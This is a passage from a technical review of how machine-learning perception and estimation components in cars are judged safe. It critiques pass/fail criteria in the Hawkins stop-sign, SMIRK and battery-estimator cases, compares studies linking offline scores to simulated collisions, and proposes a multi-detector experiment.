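Hawkins starts with three requirements for the component. It must detect a stop sign in 95% of frames in which one stands on the planned path within 80 metres, and locate the sign to within 1.2 metres. The third requirement, on false detections, is ambiguous. Where there is no sign, the component must not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that at most 1% of frames may contain a false sign, or that the network must not report a false sign with a confidence above 99%. The second reading would permit a false sign in every frame at 98% confidence. Even under the first, a camera that records ten frames per second could produce a false sign every ten seconds, so the decision stage would have to filter out false signs.

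Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. For a single type of object, this is simply the average precision, the area under the curve of precision against recall:

AP = ∫ p(r) dr, from r = 0 to R

Here p(r) is the precision at recall r, and R is the highest recall that the detector reaches at any cut-off. Precision cannot exceed 1, so the area cannot exceed R. An average precision of 0.90 therefore guarantees only that the detector finds at least 90% of the signs at its most lenient cut-off. (Some benchmarks approximate the curve with a few points, and their result can be slightly higher than R.)

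Suppose a detector finds 900 of 1,000 signs with no false detections, and never reports the other 100 at any cut-off. Its average precision is 0.90, so it passes, although it misses 10% of the signs and the original requirement allows 5%. It would miss more in a car that uses a stricter cut-off. Raising the required average precision to 0.95 would ensure that some cut-off reaches a recall of 95%, but the car might use a different one. Measuring recall at the car's cut-off, on signs within 80 metres, would avoid the problem.

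Hawkins acknowledges the gap and writes that developers need to justify that the chosen threshold satisfies all three original requirements, and to understand how the separate measures combine into one score. For position, he asks them to calculate distances from the video images and show that an IoU that violates the average-precision requirement also violates the 1.2-metre limit. His example does not include these calculations, and he asks for the converse of what developers need to show, which is that a box in the wrong position always fails the IoU rule.

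A sign 0.75 metres wide and 80 metres away illustrates the difference, assuming that a box counts as correct at an IoU of 0.5. A box shifted sideways by 0.32 metres has an IoU of about 0.4 and fails, although it is well within 1.2 metres of the sign. A box centred on the sign but with half its area has an IoU of 0.5 and passes. But if the car estimates distance from the size of that box, it will place the sign 113 metres away, an error of 33 metres. To keep the error within 1.2 metres, the width of the box would have to be right to within about 1.5%. If the car instead takes the distance from a map or another sensor, the IoU is little help in judging whether the car meets the requirement.

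The case also has trouble with the other checks:

- **Tracing.** Nobody can recalculate the 95% from the vehicle's limit. If a car passes 20 stop signs, misses one completely and sees the others in every frame, it can meet the 95% requirement and still drive past a stop sign.
- **Conditions.** The requirement covers four levels of fog, from none to high, while the test result refers to a haze setting of 0.5. Without a conversion between the two scales, a reader cannot tell whether the network meets the requirement in medium or high fog. Hawkins suggests that developers could renegotiate the requirement so that the system operates only up to a certain level of fog. The car would then have to measure fog on the same scale.
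- **Data.** If the images are evenly spread, there are roughly 1,200 per type of sign. That is fewer than the 1,728 combinations of conditions in the requirement, although some of those are impossible. Developers fill gaps with artificial rain, fog and glare. The case gives neither the size of the separate verification set nor a confidence level.
- **Trivial passes.** A network that reports nothing has an average precision of zero, so silence does not help it. But the stage before the network may reject dark or noisy images. The component could pass by rejecting difficult images unless testers count those as misses.
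- **Repeatability.** An outsider would need the verification images and the IoU threshold, which the requirement leaves out.

Hawkins presents the case as an illustration of a single iteration, not as a product's safety case, so the missing numbers are understandable. A developer who copied the 0.90 figure into a real specification would still have to supply them.

### SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking system with public data

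*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the ML component of an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. A radar finds an object and estimates the time to a collision. If that time is under four seconds, a network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If the network detects one, the car brakes unless an anomaly detector rejects the image for differing too much from the training data. The ODD is deliberately limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian, no other traffic and a top speed of 70 km/h.

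An independent team tested the component on 208,884 images that its developers had not used:

| Requirement | Network alone | With the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections in at least 93% of images, up to 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses in at most 7% of images, up to 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections in at most 0.1% of images, up to 80 m | 0.21% (fails) | 0.015% |
| Two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences, up to 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% (fails) |

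The component also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, and its largest error was 12.8 centimetres. Borg and colleagues conclude that the version with the anomaly detector meets all requirements. But they compare the result for five-image sequences with a limit of 3%, whereas the requirement is success in 99% of sequences. Neither version meets all the requirements if this one is applied as written. The anomaly detector removes most false detections but raises the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927.

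Almost all of the additional pedestrians missed are men. With the anomaly detector, the component misses 3.8% of men and 0.13% of women, compared with about 0.1% of each without it. In the published counts, every additional miss occurs within 50 metres. If men and women are equally common at that distance, as they are in the data overall, the component misses about 9% of nearby men, above its limit of 7%. The anomaly detector may be flagging the clothing of one of the few simulated male figures as unfamiliar. The log of erroneous behaviour lists partly visible pedestrians and distant children as weaknesses, but not men.

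Real results for partly visible pedestrians, whose boxes touch the edge of the image, also show how average precision differs from recall. The network's average precision for them is 0.93, which would satisfy Hawkins's threshold, but its recall at the chosen cut-off is only 84%. With the anomaly detector, recall falls to 78%. Under the requirements, the component must perform as required in all situations within the ODD, so the criterion fails the check on triggering conditions even though its averages look good.

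The percentages depend on the mix of images as well. Borg and colleagues divide correct detections by all images, including those without a pedestrian. About 4% of the images up to 80 metres contain no pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would score 96.3%. If a tenth of the images were empty, a perfect detector would score 90% and fail. The limit on false detections, however, is lenient because so few images are empty. It would allow a false pedestrian in about 2.7% of the empty images.

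Borg and colleagues took the 93% threshold from an example in the AMLAS guidance and adapted other limits from earlier research, rather than deriving them from an accident rate. They also tested the whole system in simulated drives, which helps to show whether the component's score reflects hazardous behaviour. They ran 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, chosen from 2,430 combinations of conditions to cover every pair of conditions, and the car collided in two. In both cases, the component recognised the pedestrian as soon as the radar reported a possible collision. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which barely slowed before hitting them. The recorded delay starts only with the radar's report, so it would not reveal a late report, and the component can get a perfect detection score in a drive that ends in a collision.

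A criterion can also count a correct detection as an error. Most of the remaining false detections were of real children far away whose predicted boxes overlapped too little with the labels, so braking for them would have been right.

The case gives no confidence intervals, and it counts frames of the same simulated crossing separately. But it does well on the last two checks. Its limits on both misses and false detections exclude detectors that report nothing or everything, and anybody can download the code, the test reports and the 185 gigabytes of images. The drawback of this openness is that the project largely removed the record of who contributed what. Borg and colleagues report that industry partners were highly reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability.

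### A battery estimator without a pass mark

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that estimates a car battery's charge as a percentage. The network reads voltage, current and temperature over 300 time steps. Underestimating the charge is the most dangerous error, because the car may then overcharge the battery until it releases gas into the passenger compartment. A simple non-AI monitor tracks voltage and temperature and can block the network's output.

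The case requires the system to detect or withstand typical sensor failures, such as a signal that is stuck, shifted, oscillating or out of range. The researchers tested stuck signals by fixing one input bit at a time at 0 or 1 and comparing the network's estimates with those from intact data. Faults in the voltage signal caused the largest errors. With bits stuck at 1, the effect depended on the charge. One voltage fault mattered only below about 44% charge, and one current fault only above about 73%.

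The case sets no limit on these errors, so the test cannot be passed or failed. The test also compares the network's output with its own earlier output rather than the battery's true charge. The training data contain only discharge cycles, although the worst hazard occurs during charging. The study leaves testing the monitor to future work.

The root mean square error would make a poor criterion because it treats underestimates and overestimates alike and averages over the whole cycle. An estimate that is 20 percentage points too low during 1% of the cycle, and otherwise perfect, has an error of only 2 points. A better criterion would limit the largest underestimate near full charge. If the charger stops when the estimate reaches 100%, an estimate that is 5 points too low lets the battery charge to 105%. Engineers could derive the limit from how much overcharging the cells tolerate and how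 quickly the monitor intervenes. This would link the component's error to the hazard more directly than any of the stop-sign requirements do.

### Do component scores predict how a car drives?

For perception, engineers need experiments to establish that link. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) report the most relevant one in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They installed 16 laser-scanner detectors in turn in the same simulated car and left the tracking, planning and control software unchanged. With each detector, the car drove 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic. Average precision had a correlation of 0.90 with the number of collisions. Giving nearby objects more weight raised the correlation to 0.96. Scores that measured how much the detector's errors changed the planned path had lower correlations, 0.77 and 0.65, although they seem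 closer to the driving task.

These figures support ordinary detection scores more strongly than critics of average precision might expect. But Schreier and colleagues calculated the scores on the same drives where they counted collisions, while a developer has to use a separate test to predict collisions on future drives. The 16 detectors also came from only eight designs, each saved at two stages of training. Even if all 16 were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.90 would run from about 0.74 to 0.97, so the advantage of weighting by distance is uncertain.

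In the earlier simulation by Liao and colleagues, a safety score also improved the match with collisions. Distance and coverage therefore seem to add information, but the size of the benefit varies.

Results are less encouraging for networks that produce a path or steering commands directly. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) found a correlation of only 0.39 between mean squared error on recorded data and success in simulated driving, and 0.65 for the best measure. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison with 82 models on more difficult routes. Two measures favoured in the 2018 study had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56, while a new measure that gives errors more weight when the network is uncertain reached 0.69. Aich and colleagues say the link is weak because most recordings lack dangerous moments,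 error measures treat safe and unsafe deviations alike, and small errors build up once the network controls the car.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for eight planners. A combined score for safety, progress and comfort on recorded scenes had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score in simulation. The collision component had a correlation of only 0.45, partly because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on it. *iPad* (2025) reported a negative correlation between collision scores and driving performance in simulation across 20 saved versions of a driving network. The likely cause is that other road users in the recordings did not react to the car, whereas simulated ones did.

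| Study | What drove the car | Measure | Outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schreier and colleagues | 16 detectors, one planner | Average precision | Collisions | 0.90 |
| Schreier and colleagues | 16 detectors, one planner | Average precision weighted by distance | Collisions | 0.96 |
| Liao and colleagues | Detectors in a simulated car | Detection score with safety score | Collision rate | 0.93 |
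| *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* | Driving networks | Mean squared error | Success rate | 0.39 |
| Aich and colleagues | 82 driving networks | Error weighted by uncertainty | Driving score | 0.69 |
| Wang and colleagues | 8 planners | Collision component | Driving score | 0.45 |

A driving score is not a safety measure, so some of these correlations reveal little about hazardous behaviour. Under one of the two scoring rules that Wang and colleagues describe, each penalty for driving too slowly multiplies the score by 0.7 and hitting a pedestrian multiplies it by 0.5, so two penalties for slow driving lower the score more than hitting a pedestrian does. A planner with the best collision result on recorded scenes came fifth in simulated driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this ranking to penalties for cautious driving, but that explanation is doubtful because the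 scoring rule they chose for the comparison counts slow driving separately.

None of these studies used a full-size car. Aich and colleagues drove small remote-controlled vehicles, including one on a pedestrian plaza. Their new measure did best in short, controlled tests, but on longer routes the plain error in steering and speed had a higher correlation with the driving score.

### An experiment with many detectors

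Correlations show whether a score ranks detectors in roughly the right order, but not whether a threshold separates safe detectors from unsafe ones. If all 16 detectors in a study cause too many collisions, a correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a threshold that passes every one of them. An experiment could measure the error that matters for a pass/fail criterion, the share of unsafe detectors that pass:

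1. **Fix the limit.** Define a detector as unsafe if it causes a preventable collision in more than, say, 1% of pedestrian encounters. A collision is preventable if the same car avoids it when it receives the true positions of all objects.
2. **Collect detectors.** Choose about 60 from many designs, sensors and stages of training. Include some that are weak in only one condition, such as fog, and some built to pass trivially by rejecting most detections or enlarging every box.
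3. **Fix the criteria.** Write down each measurement, threshold, confidence level and dataset before the drives begin. Apply them to recordings that play no part in the drives.
4. **Drive.** Put every detector through the same randomly drawn encounters with the same planner and brakes. Count unnecessary hard braking as well as collisions, or a car that never moves will look safe.
5. **Compare.** For each criterion, calculate the share of unsafe detectors that pass and the share of safe ones that fail.

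Suppose 30 of the 60 detectors are unsafe. A criterion that passes 12 of those 30 has a 40% error rate on unsafe detectors, however well its score correlates with collisions. If another criterion passes none of the 30, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that it passes fewer than about 10% of such detectors. This claim assumes that the detectors are independent, so 30 versions of one network would not be enough. A criterion that fails every detector would also pass no unsafe ones, so the share of safe detectors it passes matters too.

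The test has to include many encounters. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) compared five ways of choosing which parts of a camera image a detector processes, with 465 simulated drives for each. Preventable collisions ranged from 2 to 8 per method. If two methods were equally dangerous, a split at least as uneven as 2 to 8 would still occur about 11% of the time. The paper therefore presents its results as evidence about braking behaviour, not driving safety.

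With 3,000 encounters per detector, collision rates of 0.4% and 1.7% would produce about 12 and 51 collisions. The two detectors' confidence intervals would then usually fall on opposite sides of the 1% limit. Detectors whose interval includes the limit would count as "not determined", as in Patel and Jung's method. Testing 60 detectors would require 180,000 encounters, which 20 computers could simulate in about a week if each encounter took a minute. For comparison, Schreier and colleagues needed three days on one graphics card to drive a single detector along their 36 routes, but only about four minutes to calculate its scores.

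The results would hold for one planner, and a more cautious planner might make some unsafe detectors safe. Researchers should repeat the drives with a second planner to see whether the same criteria still work. Simulated images are another weakness. *Check Your Blind Spots* left two parts of its system out of the simulation because they had been trained on real images. A smaller trial with a full-size car and dummy pedestrians on a test track could show whether detectors that fail in simulation also fail there.

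### Six kinds of measurement compared

Until someone runs such an experiment, the column on hazardous behaviour in the table below is based on little evidence. The other columns describe what each kind of measurement can achieve when a developer uses it well.

| Measurement | Traces to the vehicle's limit? | Predicts hazardous behaviour? | Holds in every condition? | Confidence with independent units? | Resists trivial passes? | Can an outsider repeat it? |
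|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection accuracy, weighted by danger | Yes, through an error budget | Promising results in simulation | If each condition has its own limit | Yes, if testers count drives | Only with limits on both missed and false objects | Yes, with the data, labels and weights |
| Robustness | No established link | Untested | Only for the changes tested | A proof covers single images, not the road | No, a constant output passes unless it must also be right | Yes, with fixed software and hardware |
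| Neuron coverage | No | No, higher coverage found fewer defects in one study | No | No failure rate to estimate | No, artificial images can raise it | Yes, with the network and tests |
| ODD coverage | Only by showing where a failure rate applies | No | Shows which conditions were tested, not passed | Can require enough drives per condition | No, a blind detector passes | Yes, with the list of conditions and data |
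| Uncertainty and monitoring | Yes, if testers count wrong outputs that reach the planner | Some evidence for driving networks, little for detectors | Often not, cut-offs may fail in new conditions | Yes, if testers count drives | Only with a limit on missed objects | Yes, with the cut-off and data |
| Process evidence | Can document the link but not supply the number | Untested | Can reveal missing conditions | No | No, good records can describe a poor detector | Partly, since reviewers may disagree |
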